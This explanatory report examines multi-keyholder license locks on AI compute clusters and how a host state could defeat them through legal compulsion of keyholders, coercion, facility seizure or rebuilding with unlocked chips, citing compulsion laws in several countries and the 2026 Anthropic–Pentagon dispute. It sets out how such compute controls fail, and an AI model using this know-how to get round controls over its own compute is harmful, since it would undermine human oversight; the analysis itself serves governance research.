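# Whether Multi-Keyholder Control of AI Compute Survives State Coercion and Seizure

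## How multi-keyholder control works and where a state can attack it

Multi-keyholder control is a proposed safeguard for the large clusters of specialized chips that train and run AI models. The chips work only while several independent people or bodies, each holding a secret cryptographic key, keep authorizing them. It is meant to prevent anyone, whether a company's chief executive, a thief or a head of government, from using such a cluster alone. No developer has disclosed a frontier AI cluster that runs this way, so much of the evidence on how the safeguard would fare must come from comparable cases.

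The host state, meaning the state where the data center is located, may already have jurisdiction over the keyholders and be able to send police into the building. This makes it an unusual opponent for multi-keyholder control, since thieves have to find the keyholders and break in.

### Why chips are the point of control

AI compute, meaning the chips and the data centers that house them, is easier to control than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI development also needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large clusters are easy to detect because they use so much power; 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Access to chips can be restricted, because a chip that one party is using is unavailable to another, whereas anybody can copy a published algorithm.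 Regulators can also count chips and measure their performance. Finally, very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that is still narrow: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the finest circuits. A lock in nearly every new AI chip is conceivable because so few companies would have to build it in.

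Sastry and colleagues note that whoever possesses a chip can exclude everyone else from using it by disconnecting the network or the power. A state that takes over a data center would therefore ordinarily control its use as well. License locks are meant to separate possession of the chips from the ability to run them.

### How a license lock works

An operating license is a signed, expiring permission that a locked chip needs to keep working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the mechanism down to the circuit level.

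A small circuit on the chip first generates a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip's owner sends the nonce to whoever has the authority to approve use. If they approve, they sign it with a private key that never leaves their custody, and the signed result is the license. The owner returns the license to the chip, where the circuit checks the signature against a matching public key wired permanently into the silicon. (Anyone can verify a signature with the public key, but only the private key can make one.) If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to a counter, and each authorized operation subtracts one. When the counter reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work. The counter also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on.

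The random number stops an owner from saving one license and reusing it indefinitely. With 128 random bits in each request, the chance that an old license fits a new request is negligible. The chip stores only the public key, so an attacker who opens it finds nothing that would help forge a license.

Designers rely on licenses that expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to switch off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a license the authority can decline to renew is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The license lifetime, which is how long a chip keeps running after its last license, is a design choice. Petrie suggests licenses valid for days, so that a broken network link does not halt a data center, but anyone who seized the data center could also keep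 using the chips until the licenses expired.

Commercial products similar to the lock already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses that unlock functions on chips they already have. The paper divides any such system into a license, a meter and a throttle. The meter might track clock cycles, energy or data moved, and the throttle might stop the chip or slow it.

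Whoever holds a cluster's only signing key controls the cluster. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how stakeholders might govern AI agents, treats custody of the key as a basic trust assumption for this reason. Multi-keyholder control divides custody among several parties. In one version, the chip stores several public keys and counts the valid signatures it receives. In another, the keyholders have shares of one private key and can produce a signature only by acting together. Either way, the chip's check is purely mathematical, so a signature given at gunpoint passes just as a willing one does. Most of the ways a state can attack these schemes follow from this.

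### The proposals and how far they have come

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described multiparty control as a way to distribute the "start switch" for large training runs. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues recognized that this would stop one actor from taking a dangerous step alone, but would also give great power to each holder of a veto. Keyholders would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of that information is commercially sensitive. The paper describes hardware enforcement of this kind as "highly speculative."

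As a precedent, they cite permissive action links (PALs), the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, which they describe as requiring several authorized people to unlock a weapon. The history supports part of the comparison. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, American officials wanted PALs partly to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon." President Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies in Europe until plans to install the locks were under way. A locked AI cluster on foreign soil poses a similar problem, because the hardware is within another government's reach and the lock has to travel with it.

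Permissive action links (PALs) enforce the president's decision on nuclear use against everyone below him. An analysis of nuclear command in War on the Rocks describes the link as a code that someone must enter before the warhead arms, one barrier in a system meant primarily to prevent use before the president authorizes it. Multi-keyholder control of AI compute would have to hold against the president as well, and PALs are no precedent for that.

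The next design came in April 2025, in a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Petrie and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure beside a second chip, the guarantee processor, which inspects everything going in and out and can enforce rules on what the AI chip does. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Operating licenses are one of many possible uses, and the design allows them to require a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. *Part III* of the series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines what those voting rules would mean between states.

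Petrie's embedded off-switch, from September 2025, scatters thousands of small license-checking circuits across the chip instead of relying on one. Each controls an essential function, such as the routing of data, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging nearby logic. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 such circuits would take up roughly half a percent of an H100. Petrie recommends that several parties guard the signing key together, so that a thief cannot get it from any one of them, but leaves approval of chip use by several independent parties to future work. He considers three attacks on the system outside the chip (destroying the keys, stealing them and cutting the network), but not an order to the keyholders to sign. That omission is reasonable in a hardware paper, but it means that the most detailed design available is of little help on the question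 of state coercion.

None of this is close to deployment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale in April 2026 and put multiparty control of training runs on the lowest step, "speculative." Multiparty control had no prototype, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. The paper rated off-switches and flexHEGs one step higher, as technically plausible but needing research and development.

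*WADJET* (November 2026) describes a small accelerator, built on a reprogrammable chip, whose controls the ordinary processor can reach only through a gate. Each command arrives in sealed, numbered packets. However, a single authority supplies the key, and the prototype has to trust the program that loads it. Engineers have therefore built such a gate at small scale in the laboratory, but the arrangements among keyholders are still only proposals. O'Gara and colleagues also treat the issuing of licenses by several parties as an open research question.

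Even a finished design would take years to affect frontier development. *Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that locked chips would displace older ones there 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on built-in locks. If that work started in December 2026, the shift would come between 2030 and 2034. Of the eight proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four already include kill-switches and three include licenses enforced by the chip's firmware.

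### Thresholds and blocking sets

The central choice in any such scheme is how many keyholders must agree. Under an m-of-n threshold, at least m of the n keyholders have to sign before the chips will run. That number also fixes how many can stop them. If enough keyholders refuse that fewer than m are left, no license appears, and the smallest group able to do this is the blocking set. Its size is n − m + 1. (Aarne and Petrie give n − m in passing, which is one too few: under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave three people to sign.)

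| Rule | Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, so with five keyholders, each extra signature required to run the chips reduces the number of refusals needed to stop them by one. This tradeoff matters because a state may want either result. In forced activation, it makes keyholders authorize a use they would have refused. In forced shutdown, it makes them withhold authorization so that others lose the use of the chips.

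If a government coerces two of the five keyholders, it can neither run nor stop the chips under a 3-of-5 rule. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it still cannot run them, but it can shut them down. If it coerces a third keyholder, it can do both under 3-of-5 but still cannot run the chips under 4-of-5. The stricter rule is therefore better against a state that wants to use the cluster and worse against one that wants to deny it to somebody else. The original proposal by Sastry and colleagues takes this tradeoff to the extreme by requiring every party to sign, so a state would have to coerce all the keyholders to run a job but only one to prevent it.

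Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator might hold one of the keys. If so, under a 4-of-5 rule, the state would need three more signatures to run the chips but only one more refusal to stop them.

How much weight the risk of forced shutdown deserves depends on where the data center is. The host state hardly needs the keyholders to force a shutdown, because it can cut the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete power-off as the dependable last resort of any control regime, since one operator can do it for a whole facility from a single point. A large blocking set therefore gives little protection against the host. It does protect against a government that can reach some keyholders but not the building, and against bad luck, because a keyholder who dies or loses a key has the same effect as one who refuses.

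Adding keyholders makes coercion harder only if a state must pressure each one separately. Under a 5-of-9 rule, a state needs five keyholders to authorize an action or to block one, compared with three under a 3-of-5 rule. But if all nine must obey the same court, a single order can compel them all, and the extra keyholders add no protection against it.

At the opposite extreme, any single signature keeps the chips running. Aarne and Petrie propose this rule for licenses issued by a set of major states, so that no government could switch off another's chips unless all the rest joined in. With five signatories, the blocking set is five, which makes it very hard to force a shutdown through the keys. But the rule gives almost no protection against forced activation, however many keyholders there are, because a state that holds one of the keys can sign for itself.

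### Running the chips and changing their rules

Keyholders can have a veto over whether the chips run at all and over the rules the chips enforce while running, such as a cap on the size of a training run. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie recommend, these two decisions require different numbers of approvers, each of which is a major state or bloc. Every approver must sign a change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, three months in their example, and the chips then lock unless a smaller group extends the version unchanged. That group might be a majority of approvers or a single one.

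The two decisions have separate thresholds to prevent hostage-taking. If both needed unanimity, one approver could threaten to let every data center shut down unless the others met its demands. Worse, an approver that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and switch off everybody else's.

Under the split arrangement, if one signature is enough for an extension, a state that controls one approver can keep the chips running indefinitely, but only under the rules already in force. That limit protects against the state only if the rules forbid what it wants to do, and often they could not. A chip can check a cap on training size, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that misuse usually depends on what people do with a result after it leaves the chip, and no rule on the chip can detect that. An approver could also cheat by joining the others in signing stricter rules,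 then quietly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centers.

The threshold for changing the rules has to be at least as high as the threshold for running the chips, or a state will attack the rules first. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could alter the conditions for accepting later updates. A government that could force through one such update might make itself the only approver. Wiring the public keys into the silicon, as Petrie does, prevents this. But if the chip stores each keyholder's key separately, nobody can remove a captured keyholder for the life of the hardware.

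The protection also depends on what a signature covers. Under multiparty control as Sastry and colleagues conceived it, keyholders approve or refuse individual jobs, whereas a general operating license approves a period of running time. Until that license lapses, a state that controls the cluster can run anything the rules permit without forcing anyone to sign.

### Four routes for a state

A state can defeat the scheme by targeting the keyholders rather than the lock. It can compel them by law, through a statute, a court order or emergency powers. Where available, this is the easiest route, because one law or order can bind every keyholder in the country at once, so the threshold m hardly matters. The state can also coerce keyholders in person, with threats, detention or violence. The threshold matters more in this case, because the state has to find and coerce at least m keyholders to run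 the chips, or n − m + 1 to stop them.

A state can also seize the facility without coercing the keyholders. It then controls the chips and the power supply, and can run the chips until the last license expires. After that, it needs either new signatures or a way to defeat the locks. Whether it can defeat them depends on how well the hardware resists tampering by an attacker that has a national laboratory and no need for secrecy.

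The last route is to rebuild without locks, by buying, making or diverting AI chips that run without outside authorization. The choice of threshold does not affect this route. The main constraint is the state's replacement time, the time it needs to assemble unlocked hardware equal to the governed compute it cannot use. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state able to produce its own chips could gradually leave any locked regime, though other states would have a chance to react. They added in 2025 that no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

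## Laws that let a state order keyholders to cooperate

Several states have laws that force private parties to help the government with locked technology or defense work. Legislators wrote them for arms factories, telephone companies and encrypted messages, and no court is known to have ruled on an order to authorize an AI cluster. Whether these laws apply to a keyholder depends mainly on whether the government demands the key itself, a signature made with it, or a new way around the lock. The government may also demand that the keyholder stay silent. The Defense Production Act in the United States is the closest fit for an order to sign. The British and Australian laws mostly serve investigations, and a government would have to interpret them broadly to keep a data center running.

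### Handing over the key

A government needs a keyholder's cooperation only once if it gets a copy of the key. Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, is the best-known American example. Ladar Levison ran it from Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to monitor one account. When Levison resisted, a federal court issued a warrant on July 16 for the private keys that protected every customer's traffic. He lost his challenge on August 1 and then delivered the keys as 11 pages of nearly illegible print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. Levison gave in on August 7 and closed the company the next day. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, but only because he had not raised his main arguments in time, and it did not decide whether the government may take a key that opens everyone's data in order to read one person's.

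The warrant in Lavabit was part of a criminal investigation. A government that wanted a signing key to train a model would need another legal basis, or a pretext.

In Britain, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) lets an authority with the necessary permission, usually from a judge, require a person to make encrypted information readable or, in special circumstances, to hand over the key. But section 49(9) exempts keys that are intended only for generating electronic signatures and have not been used for anything else. A license-signing key fits that description almost exactly. A keyholder who also used the key to encrypt files would lose the exemption, so a scheme with British keyholders should forbid any other use.

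Hardware can also make a key difficult to hand over. Banks and certificate authorities keep signing keys in tamper-resistant modules that sign messages but do not export the key. An official can still seize the module or order its owner to use it.

### Signing on the government's behalf

Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president two relevant powers. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets him put defense contracts ahead of all others and, to secure that priority, make any capable person accept them. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The section excludes contracts of employment, so he could not use it to conscript a keyholder onto the government's staff, but he might still use it to order a service from a firm or from an individual who sells one.

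Some of these powers have a firmer legal basis than others. After the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI developer Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that agencies routinely use priority orders, including for software. A priority order moves the government to the front of the queue for something the supplier already sells. Forcing a company to take on new work goes much further, as does controlling how it distributes its services. The government has barely used this second power, known as the allocation power, since the Korean War.

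Much therefore depends on whether a signature is an existing service or a new one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lets a supplier reject a rated order (one with a defense priority rating) if it is for "a service not performed." The government would argue that a keyholder who signs licenses for a cluster every week already performs this service, and that the next signature requires the same computation as the last. The keyholder would answer that its service is review, and that it doesn't offer signatures without review.

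Rozenshtein analyzes a similar dispute over AI models. If the government demands an existing model without the developer's contractual restrictions, he finds both sides' arguments plausible but thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. He sees a retrained model as much more like a new product, so the government's position is weaker if it demands retraining. Forcing a keyholder to renew a license resembles the first demand, because the keyholder's equipment and software do not have to change. Forcing a keyholder to sign new rules for the chips is harder to classify, especially if the keyholders have never changed the rules before.

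The same regulation lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment," so a keyholder could strengthen its case for refusal in advance by publishing its review procedure and applying it to every customer. However, all these grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the Commerce Department can remove them.

The keyholder would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize such an order. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, contends that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply. Federal agencies read the statute more broadly. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, which makes courts skeptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous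 text, favors Baker's reading.

Title I may also lapse soon. An amendment in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the act's expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* confirms that the bill became law in early September. Unless Congress extends the act again, the government will lose its best tool for ordering keyholders to sign. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the act until September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0. The limit would do little to protect keyholders, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

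The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialed. Orders under the act support a case already before a court. A court might therefore use it to order keyholders to unlock seized chips for investigators to search, but it is a poor basis for ordering them to enable months of model training.

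Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 added a system of notices to the Telecommunications Act 1997. A technical assistance notice requires a provider to give help it can already give, which can include removing electronic protection that the provider applied. This could cover a chipmaker that holds a license key. But the notice must serve law enforcement or national security, and the recipient must be a "designated communications provider." That category is broad and includes makers of some equipment and software, but it may not include an academic or auditor who only holds a key.

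China's National Intelligence Law applies to organizations and citizens generally. Article 7 requires them to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request their help. Lawyers for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not authorize the state to make the company install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters when no independent court will enforce its limits. For the same reason, a keyholder in China could not rely on a court to block an order to run a cluster, even if running one is not "intelligence work."

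### Building a way around the lock

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple had to write software that disabled the phone's limits on guessing the passcode, and to sign it, since an iPhone rejects system software without Apple's signature. In a later brief, the Justice Department pointed out that it could have asked for the source code and the signing key instead. Apple fought the order. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recounts that the FBI then paid an outside party to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, which left open whether the order was lawful.

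A magistrate judge in Brooklyn did rule on a similar request that month, and refused it. He concluded that the government was seeking power Congress had chosen not to give it. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because that act expressly grants the power to compel, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws.

A state that cannot obtain enough signatures may instead demand that the chipmaker issue an update that rewrites the approval rules. An m-of-n scheme therefore gives little protection if one American company alone controls the update key. If the public keys are wired into the silicon, as in Petrie's design, the chipmaker could truthfully say that it has no software fix for chips already in use.

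Britain can demand new capabilities more directly. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which may require the operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. In January 2025 the Home Office served one on Apple. According to the Washington Post, the notice required Apple to provide access to backups that users anywhere in the world had protected with its strongest encryption setting. Apple responded in February by withdrawing the setting from Britain. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new notice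 in September covering only British users.

Apple could deny the British government the capability by withdrawing a product. A chipmaker could similarly stop selling locked chips in the country, but a government that wants chips without locks would have little reason to object.

Section 317ZG of Australia's law bars any notice that would require a provider to build a "systemic weakness," defined as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. A new master key for every chip of one model would probably breach the ban. A license for one named cluster probably would not, because it is tied to that cluster's random numbers and is useless elsewhere. The ban therefore protects other people's chips better than the cluster the state wants to use. A separate rule prevents the government from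 using a capability notice to make a provider develop a new means of removing electronic protection. That helps a chipmaker that has no such means, but not a keyholder who only has to sign.

### Keeping the order secret

A secret order is especially useful against a threshold scheme because it isolates the keyholders. If a government serves orders on three keyholders under a 3-of-5 rule and forbids them to talk, the other two may see nothing unusual, and each recipient may believe that the others signed freely. None of them can organize a refusal or warn the public.

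These laws commonly let the state silence recipients. A court barred Levison from discussing the demands on Lavabit while he fought them. In Britain, a RIPA notice can include a secrecy requirement, and breaching it carries up to five years in prison. A British operator also may not reveal a technical capability notice without the home secretary's permission. In Australia, anyone who discloses a notice without authorization faces up to five years in prison. China's Article 7 requires people to keep the intelligence secrets they learn. Title I of the Defense Production Act has no comparable general ban, although the government can classify the details of an order.

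Secrecy does not always last. In April 2025 the British tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to hide the existence of Apple's case and the names of the parties. Keyholders can also make secrecy less useful by agreeing to record every signature and its stated purpose in a log they can all read. A coerced signature would still work, but the other keyholders would know it had been made.

### Penalties, appeals and speed

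| Power | Whom the state can order | Maximum penalty | How to challenge it | How fast it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act, Title I | Any person or company capable of the work | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Request to the Commerce Department; federal court | Reply due in 6 hours to 15 working days |
| US All Writs Act | Third parties closely connected to a pending case | Contempt of court, with no fixed limit | Objection to the judge, then appeal | Apple had five business days to object in 2016 |
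| UK RIPA, section 49 | Anyone believed to have the key to lawfully obtained data | Two years in prison; five in national security cases | Judicial review, or a defense at trial | A reasonable period set in the notice |
| UK technical capability notice | Telecommunications and postal operators | Court injunction, then contempt | Review by the home secretary; tribunal | Months, if the operator contests it |
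| Australian assistance and capability notices | Designated communications providers | About A$10 million for a company at 2018 rates | Court review of legality, not of merits | Assistance: immediate if urgent. Capability: normally 28 days' consultation |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Any organization or citizen | 15 days' detention, or prosecution for a crime | Complaint to a higher authority | No fixed period |

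The American penalty looks trivial beside the value of a frontier cluster, and the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section requires a conviction for a willful violation, which takes time. But under a separate section on injunctions, the government can ask a federal court to enforce an order (U.S. Code, 2023). A keyholder who then refuses is in contempt, and the judge can keep raising the fines, or jail an individual, until the keyholder signs. Pressure on Levison built up in this way, and the process would work far faster than a prosecution.

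### A US order to three of five keyholders

A hypothetical cluster in Virginia operates under a 3-of-5 rule with seven-day licenses. Three keyholders are in the United States: the company that owns the chips, an auditing firm and a university institute. The other two are abroad and will not sign. This example leaves aside whether the US government could compel them. The government wants to run a job that all five have rejected.

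On Monday at 9 a.m., the government serves each American keyholder with a rated order demanding its signatures on the chips' next batch of license requests. Keyholders would ordinarily have 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or ten if it had the highest priority. If the government labels the order as emergency preparedness and says that a hazard has already occurred, it can require an answer within six hours, by 3 p.m. that day.

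The useful remedy for keyholders is a temporary restraining order from a federal court. They could also ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but this would not help in time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department has 25 working days to respond, and the keyholder must comply in the meantime unless the department grants interim relief in writing. If the department denies the request, the keyholder has 45 days to appeal to an assistant secretary in the same department, under the Code's *Adjustments, Exceptions, and Appeals*.

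Rozenshtein expects that a company in this position would comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately go to court, which can sometimes grant a restraining order within days. This is sensible for a factory, because a judge can stop the remaining deliveries and the company can argue about the rest later, but a keyholder cannot take back a signature. If all three keyholders sign on Monday afternoon and a judge intervenes on Thursday, the chips keep running until the following Monday.

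In general, the government can use the chips for no longer than the time needed to win court relief plus one license lifetime. With one-day licenses, the chips would stop within a day of the ruling. Short licenses therefore make emergency court relief much more valuable. They do not help if the compelled signature approves an entire training run or changes the rules on the chips, since the damage may be complete before the hearing.

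The keyholders could instead reject the order and let the government go to court. The two American precedents suggest a delay of weeks. Levison surrendered his keys 22 days after the warrant, and Apple had still not complied when the Justice Department dropped the San Bernardino case 41 days after the order. Neither case is a close match, because Lavabit was a tiny company whose owner at first appeared without a lawyer, Apple was one of the richest companies in the world, and the president had not declared an emergency in either case. A judge who accepted the government's account of an urgent threat might order the signatures within a day or two. A reasonable estimate of the delay is therefore two days to six weeks, and the chips would stop in the first week if nobody renewed the license.

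In this example, running the chips takes signatures from three of the five keyholders, and only three are within the government's reach. The government therefore needs all three, and one refusal or court victory is enough to block it. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, which restricted injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, would not matter much, since a keyholder needs protection only for its own signature. If a fourth keyholder moved to the United States, the government could lose one case and still run the chips, and if the fifth moved too, it could lose two.

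### Defenses open to a keyholder

A keyholder who cannot comply alone has a weak defense against a carefully written order. If the government orders one keyholder to produce a working license under a 3-of-5 rule, that person cannot do it, and American courts do not hold people in contempt for failing to do the impossible. The rated-order regulation also forbids a supplier to accept an order it cannot fill by the required date. But the government only has to rewrite the order to demand one signature, or one share of a joint signature, from each of three people. In Britain, RIPA defines a key as something that opens data "with or without other keys," which covers a key that does not work alone. The defense succeeds only when fewer keyholders than the rule requires are within the government's reach.

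A keyholder who lost or destroyed the key before the order is in a stronger position. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court confirmed that present inability to comply is a defense to civil contempt, though the person has to produce evidence of it. The UK's RIPA presumes that someone who once had a key still has it, unless they offer enough evidence to put the matter in doubt. The prosecution must then prove possession beyond reasonable doubt. Destroying the key in front of witnesses and recording it would help provide the necessary evidence in either country.

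A keyholder who destroys the key after the order arrives risks contempt, and a federal obstruction statute carries up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to impede an investigation or an agency's work. The statute also covers destruction in anticipation of such a matter, so destroying the key shortly before the order arrives is not clearly safe either. Destroying keys also makes the cluster harder to run. In the Virginia example, destroying one American key stops the government, but the cluster then depends on the two foreign keyholders to run. If three of the five keys are lost, nobody can authorize the chips again unless the scheme has a way to replace keys. A recovery procedure solves that problem but gives the government another set of people it can order to cooperate.

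Compelled speech is the least predictable defense. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. Apple argued in 2016 that code is speech and that signing the FBI's software would make the company endorse it, but the case ended before the court ruled. Rozenshtein calls the related claim about retraining AI models unsettled. He notes that the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic choices as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but that several justices doubted how far the principle goes.

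A signature on a random number looks more like turning a key than expressing an opinion. The government would add that no audience sees the signature and that anyone who learned of the order would know it was involuntary. The keyholder has a stronger case if the signed message includes a plain-language statement, such as "I have reviewed this training run and consider it safe." An order to sign that message would compel a specific and possibly false assertion. Designers could include such a statement with very little effort. Even so, a court might let the government remove the statement and demand a signature on the rest, and judges sometimes accept limits on speech for the sake of national security.

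Keyholders might promise one another, under threat of heavy damages, never to sign an unapproved run, but such contracts offer limited protection against a state order. The U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019) protects anyone who complies with a Defense Production Act order from damages and penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Courts have not settled every limit of that protection, particularly for injury claims, but breach of contract is close to the core of what it covers. The other keyholders therefore could not recover damages from one who signs under such an order, and refusing to sign risks contempt.

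## Pressure without a direct order to sign

A government that doubts it can lawfully order a keyholder to sign can instead damage the business of one that refuses. In 2026 the US government cut off the AI developer Anthropic's federal business, told military contractors to stop dealing with it, and later used export controls to take its newest models offline. Anthropic was a supplier rather than a keyholder, and the main dispute was over contract terms for its language model, Claude. The case is still the best available evidence of how well a technology company withstands a state's attack on its business, and how quickly courts help.

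### The ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which were undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defense customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses."

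Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The department held that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

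Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A Pentagon official told CNN that the act would apply to the company "regardless of if they want to or not," according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*.

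Lin later said that one threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger. But the two threats made sense together as bargaining, because they left Anthropic no way to keep both its terms and its government business.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had up to six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

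The contractor ban was the most dangerous part for Anthropic, since it reached customers who had no part in the dispute. Lawfare had warned that a designation would amount to a secondary boycott, noting that eight of the ten largest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* pointed out that Amazon was also exposed, because it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and built Claude into its own services. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it at least half its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

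Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company.

### Two statutes and two opposite rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each law in a different court. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a district court in San Francisco could hear the challenge under section 3252 of the military procurement code, but only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could hear the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief on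 Anthropic's side. Neither law had been used much, and Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported case under either, from September 2025.

Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the agency ban, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation, and on August 27 she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Fortune (2026) reported that at a hearing on July 30, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them.

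Lin replied that this was true of any company's model. Only Anthropic's public criticism set it apart, so she found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The government had also denied the company a hearing beforehand. Congress had written section 3252 for covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the contractor ban. Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

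The government's supporters thought she had missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to that concern. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

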